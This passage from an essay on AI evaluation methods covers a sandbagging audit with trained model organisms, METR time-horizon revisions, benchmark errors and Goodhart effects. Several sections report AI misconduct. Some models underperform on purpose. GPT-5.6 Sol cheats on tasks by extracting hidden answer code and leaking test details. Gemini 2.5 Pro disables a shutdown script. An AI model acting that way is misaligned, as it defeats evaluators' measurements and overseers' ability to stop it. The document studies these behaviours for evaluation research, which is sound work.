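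The investigators ran out of time before they could train any model on the cybersecurity challenges. Instead, they trained Oak on the reasoning and programming tests and checked whether its cybersecurity score improved. It did not, and they became less suspicious of Oak. This kind of indirect training had worked on Cedar, whose cybersecurity score rose by 17 points after training on an example from the science test. But Oak sandbagged only on cybersecurity, and training on the other tests did not change that. When the researchers later trained Oak on one cybersecurity solution, its score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have been enough to convince the investigators that it was sandbagging.

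However, that rise overstates the effect of removing the sandbagging. Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so more than half of the improvement came from something else. Benign models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the reference model gained ten on part of the reasoning test.

A model can fall short of its ability without hiding anything. The prompt may not bring out its best work, or earlier training may have slightly damaged its performance, and one example of a good solution can fix either problem. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always answered the same moves the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the example, and most models reached nearly 100%.

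The investigators' procedure may have inflated the measured gains. They trained each model repeatedly on the example and kept the version with the largest improvement. On a 100-question test, the score of a model that gets about half the questions right has a standard error of five points, so the best of several versions can look a few points better by chance even if training has changed nothing. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions would remove this bias.

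Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly for removing sandbagging. Nobody has yet established how large an improvement has to be before it suggests that a model was sandbagging.

### What ten model organisms can't establish

The audit used ten models across the trial and the main game, and four of them sandbagged. Ten models are too few to show that a method is reliable, but a single failure can refute a general claim. Cedar, for example, shows that a model can sandbag without leaving anything in its transcripts that a determined team will find.

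Suppose a method had caught all four sandbagging models and flagged none of the six benign ones. If the models were a random sample of the ones evaluators will meet, a method that misses half of all sandbagging models would still catch all four about 6% of the time. At the usual 95% level, the data would be compatible with a method that misses up to 53% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags up to 39% of benign ones. If 1% of models sandbag, a false-alarm rate near 39% would make almost every alarm wrong.

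The models weren't a random sample either. The red team designed those in the main game to be difficult, and all four sandbagging models were made from Llama 3.3 70B. There was only one blue team, and it couldn't repeat the game once it knew the answers. We can't tell how much of its poor result came from the methods and how much from the investigators' choices, such as which tests to leave until last. Some methods, including the sandbagging probe, were tried only after the answers were known, when it is much easier to tell which results to believe.

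The audit also cannot show how well the methods would work on a model that had developed sandbagging on its own. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models did not need to reason about when or why to underperform. A model that did reason about it might reveal the sandbagging in what it wrote, and might represent what it was doing more clearly internally, which would make it easier for a probe to detect. But it might also recognise an attempt to train the sandbagging away and perform well only during that training.

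## When is an estimator corrected, replaced or dropped?

The investigators in the sandbagging audit dropped their probe for one model after a single failed check. Deciding whether to correct, replace or drop an estimator is usually harder, because an estimator can go wrong in several ways that need different remedies.

| What has gone wrong | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test or the analysis contains errors | Reviewers find right answers marked wrong, or a bug | Correct it and recalculate every model's score |
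| Models have reached the test's ceiling | The best models solve most of the hardest tasks, and error margins become huge | Report a lower bound and add harder tasks |
| Models or developers have adapted to the test | Models do better on known questions than on equivalent new ones, or exploit loopholes | Replace exposed questions, close loopholes and test again |
| The score no longer predicts the target | Scores rise without a matching rise in what they are supposed to predict | Limit the claim, or build an estimator closer to the target |

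METR's time horizon ran into all four problems in 2026.

### Errors in the test

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing 138 of its problems. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark and were chosen because models often failed them, so the error rate can't be applied to the rest. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%.

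When evaluators audit only failures, the only scoring errors they can find are correct solutions that the tests rejected. Tests can also accept wrong solutions, which evaluators have to examine successes to find. If they correct only the wrongly rejected solutions, every model's score rises or stays the same.

Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath problems in June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier, which originally had 50. Wrong answer keys on hard problems mostly lower the scores of strong models, because weak models would have failed those problems anyway. This can make the gap between the best models and the others look smaller than it is.

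METR's January revision of the time horizon also began with fixes to the task set. METR (2026) removed 15 of its 170 tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. Adding 73 new tasks brought the total to 228.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. The fitting procedure penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow (METR 2026). Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks. The curve falls to 50% at 14.9 hours if the fitted slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, but at 11.8 hours, about a fifth sooner, if the slope is 0.7. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models' horizons less.

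METR's published error margins did not reveal this mistake, so someone had to check the method to find it. The margins come from refitting the same kind of curve to random resamples of the tasks. They show how much the result depends on the tasks, but not whether the formula is right.

### Reaching the ceiling

The January revision also raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

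After correcting its analysis in March, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR couldn't put a good upper bound on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR researcher David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was.

When a model is near the ceiling, even its results on easy tasks can have a large effect on its estimated horizon. In its March analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. With no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. There were too few failures on long tasks to constrain the other end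 of the curve.

Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in the task lengths also affect the horizon. METR estimated that 80% of its researchers' guesses at a task's length were within a factor of four of the true value, and in January it had human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks. The longest recorded lengths are probably too high on average, since a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if someone overestimated its length. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the figure.

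On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The notice was a sensible response because the estimator was still useful below that ceiling. An evaluator applying a safety rule to models with horizons above eight hours needs to know only that a model has passed that point, but she needs the actual value to calculate how fast horizons are growing.

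### Adapting to the measure

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they are being assessed start to optimise for the measure instead of the goal behind it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026) applies this principle, known as Goodhart's law, to AI. It compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected when a car was being tested for emissions and changed how the engine ran during the test.

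A model can exploit a test without its developer intending it. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids as cheating. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

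The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The values differ so much because they depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. For example, a model might cheat in five of ten attempts at a long task, succeed in two of the others and fail in three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 40% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out.

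Each choice depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the loophole. Counting cheating as failure is METR's normal practice, but it treats a model that could have solved the task honestly as if it couldn't. Leaving out the cheating attempts is only sound if the remaining ones are typical, which they wouldn't be if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied.

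Cheating is a propensity, and here it distorted an estimate of capability. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The best remedy is therefore to close the loopholes and repeat the test, because a more careful scoring rule can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

Developers can also spoil a test by training on its questions, even by accident. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Evaluators can look for this by comparing a model's performance on public and private tasks of similar difficulty, but a gap doesn't prove that the model trained on the public ones.

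About 15% of METR's tasks were public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks in RE-Bench. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on this type of problem in other tests. METR suspects the gap mainly reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate, which seems more likely than contamination.

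*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), written by someone who also wrote one of METR's tasks, describes a different kind of adaptation. It argues that the time horizon helps to cause the progress it measures. It compares the time horizon to Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would improve steadily, which Gordon Moore called "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies invested to keep up with it. Investors have cited METR's trend as a reason to bet on AI agents.

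This would be a serious objection to publishing the time horizon, but it wouldn't make the estimates inaccurate. If developers respond by making models that really can do longer tasks, the horizon should go up. The estimator fails only if its values rise more than the ability does.

### When the score stops predicting the target

On 20 November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They present results for capabilities that could speed up AI research, which they say are also becoming harder to measure. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every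 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding longer programming tasks to raise the ceiling would not have revealed these weaknesses.

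Agents also do much worse on real work than a one-week horizon might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, about one-eighteenth of a 40-hour week.

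Part of that gap may arise because the two organisations count different people's time. METR bases its task lengths on skilled newcomers, who take much longer than a project's own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who already know the work, the two horizons might disagree much less than they seem. The models and the kinds of work may also differ.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is also widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. In the rough calculation above, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes, from 13 minutes to 16. Those 80% figures are little more than guesses, because they lie far below the two-hour minimum of the data. Still, evaluators shouldn't use the growth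 of the 50% horizon to judge what agents can do reliably.

Epoch AI has made a similar comparison for its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on the organisation's own work tasks. The index may still rank models correctly, since even the best model can fall below a fixed standard. Its link to the target would be in doubt if higher-scoring models did no better at the work.

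When the link is weak, evaluators can limit the claim to the kind of task they tested or try a different measure. METR has experimented with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure relates more directly to whether AI can make research cheaper, but the trial covered one unusual project, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain.

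### Linking the old scale to the new one

If evaluators replace a test, they need a way to compare new results with old ones. They can give some models both tests, keep some of the old tasks in the new test, or do both.

Suppose model A has an ability of 1.0 on the old scale and 0.2 on the new one, and model B has 1.5 and 0.8. A difference of 0.6 on the new scale then corresponds to 0.5 on the old one. A later model takes only the new test and gets 2.0, which is 1.8 above A. Multiplying 1.8 by 0.5/0.6 gives 1.5, so its ability on the old scale is 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5.

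If B's new score should have been 0.6, the conversion factor becomes 0.5/0.4, and the later model's ability on the old scale is 3.25 instead of 2.5. An error of 0.2 in one shared model's score moves the result by 0.75 because the later model lies far beyond the two that link the scales. More shared models would reduce the error in the result, especially if some were near the top. With only one shared model, the evaluator would have to assume that both scales have units of the same size.

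METR's January revision is an example of an uneven link between two versions of an estimator. Both versions use minutes of human time, but the estimates for the retested models did not all move in the same direction.

| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
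| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes on the old suite, but METR's comparison has no new value for it. The nearest retested models are o3 and GPT-5. Applying their percentage changes to Sonnet 4.5 would give 157 or 189 minutes, but its actual new value could easily fall outside that range.

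METR had also moved to different testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems to separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks. Some horizons changed noticeably. For example, o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes. But METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation.

A weak link between old and new estimates mainly damages claims about trends. For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time of time horizons fell from 165 days on the old task suite to 131 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it is measuring a slightly different quantity. For the whole period since 2019, it combined new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but that agreement isn't evidence of how those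 three models would do on the new tasks. If their horizons fell on the new tasks as GPT-4's did, the trend would be somewhat steeper.

Even an excellent link between the old scale and a new one can't give the old scale equal units if it never had them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units.

### Is faster replacement enough?

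Tests are worth replacing often because new private tasks can't have been in a model's training data, and harder tasks raise the ceiling on what a test can measure. But models soon reach the new ceiling. If horizons double every four months, a suite that can measure up to four times the best model's horizon lasts eight months. Doubling the ceiling again adds only four months, and the tasks take people twice as long to complete, so human timings become more expensive with every version.

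A new test can also fail soon after evaluators adopt it. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, five months after dropping SWE-bench Verified.

Gasser and co-authors accept that better tests are necessary, but argue that evaluators who only replace failed tests will always be catching up. They want oversight bodies to study why a measure failed and to keep checking whether other measures still track what they should. Warning signs include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, leaked test questions, and scores that improve faster than real results. They also propose independent reviews, evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a benchmark expires unless someone shows it still works.

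They overstate some of their argument. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, which weakens their claim that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while taking it. Lasting adaptation happens when developers train the next version, which gives evaluators a chance to keep tasks private. METR's first sign of trouble with its January suite was that models were solving the tasks, which doesn't require gaming.

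Their case for outside checks is stronger. OpenAI sells models that compete on programming benchmarks, but it also audited one of those benchmarks and advised others on which to use. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

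Sunset clauses are useful mainly for tests that nobody is monitoring. A yearly clause would have retired METR's January suite far too late, since METR called it nearly saturated within weeks. A sunset clause therefore works best alongside a rule that retires the test earlier if a certain result appears.

### What to write down beforehand

Suppose a company wants to use a time horizon to decide which software repairs to give to an AI agent. Before testing any models, the team should write down what the estimate covers, such as repairs in its own code that take a new engineer between 30 minutes and eight hours, attempted with a named scaffold. It should also write down what the number does not mean. For example, the horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, a common misreading that one of the time horizon paper's main authors lists in a January note (METR, 2026).

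The checks should cover each way the estimate could fail. The team could keep half the tasks private, retest two older models whenever it changes the suite, and have engineers review a random sample of passes and failures. It should also decide in advance how to score cheating, and calculate the horizon under the other scoring rules to see whether the choice matters.

The most important check is on real work. Suppose the estimator predicts that a new agent will complete 70% of a group of repairs, and the team gives it 20 of them. The agent should complete about 14. If the prediction is right and the repairs are independent, it will complete 10 or fewer only about 5% of the time. The team could decide that, after such a result, it will stop using the horizon to assign work until it finds the cause.

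Other results should have narrower consequences. If the agent passes nearly all of the eight-hour tasks, the team can keep using the estimator for shorter repairs and report only a lower bound for longer ones. If the horizon more than doubles when cheating counts as success, the team should fix the tasks before publishing a single value. Preferably, someone other than the estimator's builder or the person who wants to deploy the agent should decide whether one of these conditions has been met.

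## How far can measurement go without a theory of the model?

Nobody can yet explain how a large language model gets from a question to an answer in enough detail to predict what it will do next. Researchers disagree about how much this limits evaluation. Some think simple tools are enough if they work on practical tasks. Others think an evaluator needs a theory of the tasks but not of the model. A third group thinks every test already contains an unwritten theory, and a fourth thinks narrow tools only postpone the need for understanding until someone has to validate them. Which view is right depends mostly on how the evaluator plans to use the estimate.

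### Starting with the simplest method

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to aim for a near-complete account of how neural networks compute their answers. In December 2025, it announced a move to more modest goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the researchers now start by choosing a distant goal, such as making future models believe they are not being tested. They can't study future models, so they pick a proxy task, which is an objective task on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. Then they try the simplest methods first and keep whatever works.

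Nanda's main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic computed the steering direction as the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one in which it was told it was in a test and one in which it was told it was talking to a real user. This didn't require knowing how the model recognises a test.

The team also learned from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first six months, the researchers judged these tools by how well they reconstructed a model's activations, and Nanda thinks he learned little in that time. Proxy tasks were more informative. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but linear probes and steering did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. People building a narrow estimator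 usually know the concept in advance, because they begin by choosing a target.

Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to test an explanation of a model's behavior. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and when the researchers stated that the shutdown did, it always complied. This is good evidence that confusion caused the behavior, since the researchers predicted the effect of the change and then observed it. But some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

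### Capabilities as dispositions

An engineer can measure how fragile a kind of glass is without knowing how cracks spread. She strikes samples with increasing force and records when they break. She does need to suspect that force matters, and to have a way of measuring force that doesn't depend on glass.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions like fragility, and that evaluators should measure them in the same way. They write the quantity to estimate as

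p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, π is the features of the situation that affect the behaviour, and θ is the hidden properties of the system. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs. Capabilities are measured by how v changes as the task becomes more demanding, and propensities by how v changes with the incentives. Both measurements are whole curves rather than single averages.

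The first illustration is arithmetic. An evaluator might suppose that success depends on the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying a problem requires, all of which she can count before any model attempts it. Suppose a model then solves nearly all two-step problems with ten-digit numbers but few ten-step problems with two-digit numbers. She can predict that it will struggle with a long invoice of small amounts, which she couldn't have predicted from an overall score of 60%. If the number of digits makes no difference, she will learn that this part of her theory was wrong.

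Their second illustration, honesty under pressure, is less convincing. They propose to vary how well the user justifies a request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation, and then record whether the system gives forbidden advice. But a model can refuse honestly, and it can give forbidden instructions that are accurate. The curve would therefore measure willingness to break a rule, and an evaluator could follow the whole procedure and still mislabel the result as honesty.

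Voudouris and colleagues' main criticism is of item response models that estimate a question's difficulty only from AI systems' answers. In such a model, a question counts as difficult because many systems failed it, and a system counts as able because it passed questions that others failed. They consider this circular, since neither the difficulty score nor the ability score is tied to anything outside the test results. The evaluator can't tell what makes a question difficult or write a new one of a chosen difficulty.

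She also can't separate the result for one system from the choice of the others. Suppose ten models that specialise in mathematics answer one question about algebra and one about Latin. Eight pass the algebra question and two pass the Latin one, so Latin ranks as harder. Then twenty models that specialise in translation are added, of which four pass the algebra question and sixteen pass the Latin one. The totals are now 12 passes for algebra and 18 for Latin, so algebra ranks as harder, although neither the questions nor the first ten models have changed.

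The objection is sound, but item response models can still be useful, because their predictions can be tested even though their numbers are defined circularly. If such a model repeatedly gives systems a 90% chance of passing new questions and they pass only half, the evaluator learns that the model is wrong. Some of the dependence on other systems is harmless, because it only shifts the zero of the scale or changes the size of its unit. The main difficulty is with questions unlike any that systems have attempted, because there are no results from which to estimate how hard they are.

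Voudouris and colleagues exempt item response models that take the difficulty of each item from a theory. In research on human memory, for example, psychologists can predict that a list will be harder to recall if the distractions between its items are those same items in a different order. METR and Zhou and colleagues also set difficulty in advance, METR by how long tasks take humans and Zhou and colleagues by rating the demands of each task.

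### The theory inside every test

A benchmark for empathy might describe someone's situation in a few lines and ask the model to pick the person's emotion from a list. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) compare such a test with a theory that divides empathy into four parts: sharing a feeling, telling one's own feelings from another person's, taking the other's perspective and regulating one's own emotions. The test covers only perspective-taking, so a model could score 95% and still respond badly to someone in distress. They cite Tessa, a helpline chatbot that an eating disorder charity withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice about weight loss and calorie deficits.

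Evaluators who call the emotion test a measure of empathy assume that recognising emotions is the main part of empathy or that the other parts accompany it. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues therefore call the choice of theory "not optional but inevitable". They propose that each test come with a short card stating the theory, the parts of the capability that the test covers, the task and its scoring, and which conclusions the results do and don't support.

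The card is based on Michael Kane's work, which divides the interpretation of a test into three inferences. The first goes from answers to a score, the second from the score to a wider set of similar tasks, and the third to behaviour outside the test. For the emotion test, the first inference is fairly safe if people agree on the right labels, and the second is reasonable if the descriptions are varied. The third, from picking labels to helping someone in distress, has almost no support.

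Filling in a card takes little work and doesn't require agreement on one theory of empathy, but the assumptions written on it may still be false. The researchers acknowledge this and note that two people may fill in the card differently for the same test. They demonstrate the card on examples but don't test whether reading one helps people make better decisions.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that tests can change the concept they are meant to measure. Goodhart's law assumes a fixed target, but Kalaitzidis worries that the target also moves. If developers build models to pass a reasoning benchmark, and researchers come to call whatever those models do "reasoning", people stop noticing the gap between the score and the original idea.

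His remedy is to start from the claim instead of the test. The evaluator states the capability, identifies the theory behind it, and works out what mechanism a system would need for that capability. She then checks whether the test can distinguish systems with that mechanism from systems that get the same score in some other way.

Kalaitzidis applies this to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for systems that learn autonomously from the world. They would judge such a system by how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and by how many hours of exposure it needs to learn a language. Kalaitzidis objects that a system might match the human figures thanks to its earlier training, without learning from feedback in the way the proposal requires. He suggests interrupting the feedback and seeing whether learning suffers. This is a good test, and an evaluator can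 run it without looking inside the system.

But he also demands that a test identify the mechanism, which Voudouris and colleagues consider unnecessary. A route planner that calculates each route and one that has memorised every route in a city perform equally well until someone closes a bridge, when only the first can find a way round. The mechanism matters here because it affects behaviour in a situation that might come up, but an evaluator who thinks of that situation can test it by closing a bridge in a simulation. She would need to know the mechanism only for situations she can't think of or can't test.

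Kalaitzidis accepts that this is an empirical question and writes that his framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions just as well. His paper contains one detailed audit but no experiment comparing the two.

### Paying for understanding later

Some researchers object that even if a narrow tool can be used without understanding the model, validating the tool still requires that understanding. A deception probe, for example, is easy to train and run, but validating it requires cases known to be deceptive, and researchers may not be able to label those without knowing what is happening inside the model. Model organisms only help if they misbehave for the intended reason, which is also hard to check.

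Defenders of narrow tools reply that a mechanistic explanation also needs behavioural evidence. A researcher who claims to have found the part of a network responsible for deception has to show that it is active when the model deceives and inactive when it doesn't, which requires the same labelled cases. Colleagues who have to act on the finding can also check behaviour far more easily than a claim about the network.

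Defenders add that some uses don't require anyone to know what the score represents. Suppose a company holds back the highest-scoring 1% of an agent's actions for a person to review. If this catches far more than 1% of the harmful actions, the probe is useful whether it detects deception, carelessness or an unusual style. They also argue that a tool nobody can fully check probably still reduces risk compared with no tool. That is only true if people don't drop other precautions because of it.

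The objection is weak for measuring abilities or detecting dangerous requests, because anyone can check whether a program runs, and experts can label requests by reading them. But it is serious for deception and sandbagging, because two models can write the same words for different reasons.

Even then, postponing the work can reduce the total. If validating a probe takes 300 hours and the probe saves two hours on each case, it makes up that time after 150 cases. But if developers replace the model after 100 cases and the validation has to start again, the first validation will have taken 100 hours more than the probe saved.

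Proxy tasks also need validating, and critics point out that the pragmatic procedure has no rule for detecting when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. For example, a lie detector could keep improving on a benchmark by recognising written plans to lie, without getting better at catching unwritten ones. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping a second, very different proxy that nobody tries to improve. If progress on the first proxy stops carrying over to the second, the first may no longer be tracking the goal. However, both proxies use today's models and could fail on a future one.

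Other critics worry that if each project has to improve a measurable result within weeks, researchers trying to understand models will drop ideas that take years to prove useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have named the applications of their theories in advance. Supporters of the pragmatic approach answer that most progress comes from modest steps, and they want some researchers to continue with basic science. This dispute over how to divide researchers' time gives no reason to distrust an estimator that predicts well today, but the most demanding uses of measurement may depend on the slower research.

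### How thermometers improved

Voudouris and colleagues think a benchmark score is much like a temperature measured without any theory of heat. In their example, someone dips eight indicators into a cup of tea, including tubes of unknown liquids with a mark on each, a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five respond, so the person records a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would get a higher number, but so might the same tea with a different set of indicators.

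Early thermometers disagreed with one another, but they improved. In the eighteenth century, instrument makers set thermometers to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the readings in between depended on the liquid. When a mercury thermometer showed 50 °C, an alcohol one showed 44 and a water one showed 26. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains why it was so hard to find out which was right. To infer a hidden quantity from a visible one, scientists need the law that connects the two, but they can't test the law without already knowing the hidden quantity. Evaluators have the same problem with hidden properties of AI models.

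In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer liquid by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, equal parts of freezing and boiling water should give 40. Mercury showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. Both theories treated heat as a substance, an idea that scientists later abandoned.

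In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault chose between types of thermometer without relying on any theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, mercury in crystal showed 360.5 and mercury in ordinary glass showed 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C, so Regnault chose air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that this wasn't a final proof, because he could always have varied something else and at some point had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

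Evaluators can apply Regnault's test to their own estimators, and several would fail it. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply when METR left out its public tasks, and the measures of evaluation awareness that Nayan and colleagues compared hardly agreed. Those measures use different methods, though, whereas Regnault's test compares instruments of the same type, such as two air thermometers.

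Consistency isn't enough, because several types of thermometer could each have been consistent and still have disagreed with one another. Agreement in one range also doesn't guarantee accuracy in another, as NYU's *Inventing Temperature* shows. During an expedition to Siberia in the 1730s and 1740s, Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F on a mercury thermometer, but the mercury had frozen, which it does at about −40 °F.

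The potter Josiah Wedgwood made a similar mistake in the 1780s, at the other end of the scale. His kilns were too hot for mercury, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank. To convert the shrinkage into ordinary degrees, he used a piece of silver whose range overlapped with mercury's at the low end and clay's at the high end. This put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F, compared with the modern value of about 1,763 °F.

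Scientists rejected Wedgwood's scale before they had a well-founded replacement. They tried the expansion of platinum, the amount of ice that a hot object melts and several other methods, each with its own doubtful assumptions. Their results broadly agreed with each other but not with Wedgwood's clay scale. Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

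*on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, explains that if instruments that work in very different ways give the same reading, they are probably responding to one real property. The essay also describes limits to the comparison between temperature and AI capability. If one model is better at Python and another at translating Latin, their ranking depends on how much of each task the evaluator includes, while measuring temperature involves no such choice. It is also unclear whether to measure a neural network alone or together with its scaffold.

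Agreement between measures can also mislead, because separate properties may rise together, as many abilities do when models get larger. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring temperature with a thermometer.

Regnault's success therefore gives little reason to expect that a single number can measure AI capability, or to trust any number far outside the range where someone has checked it.

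### What each use demands

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. When a team built a new test set for it in 2019, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Koyejo uses this result to distinguish two uses of a score in *Compass and certificate*. Developers can use a score as a compass to see which changes are improvements, and this only requires the ranking to be right. If people use the score as a certificate that a system is ready for use, its level has to be right as well.

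Measurement errors also harm different people depending on whether the measurement guides development or certifies a system. Developers misled by a measurement waste some of their own training time, but a wrong certificate usually harms people who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot first, while a regulator often has to decide before anyone has used the system.

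Between these two jobs lie several others. The table orders six uses from the least demanding to the most.

| Use | What has to be true | Can behaviour test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a model has changed | An unchanged model would give nearly the same results | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Prompting a closer look | Flagged cases include a larger share of real ones than the rest | Yes, if a closer look can settle each case |
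| Ranking models | Their order is the same on the tasks that matter | Yes, on a sample of those tasks |
| Predicting similar tasks | New tasks resemble the old ones in the ways that affect success | Yes, as results come in |
| Extrapolating to tasks too dangerous to run | The same features determine success on safe and dangerous tasks, and the curve continues | Only in part |
| Certifying that an ability is absent | The model isn't hiding it, and nobody will find a better way to bring it out | Behaviour can disprove it but not prove it |

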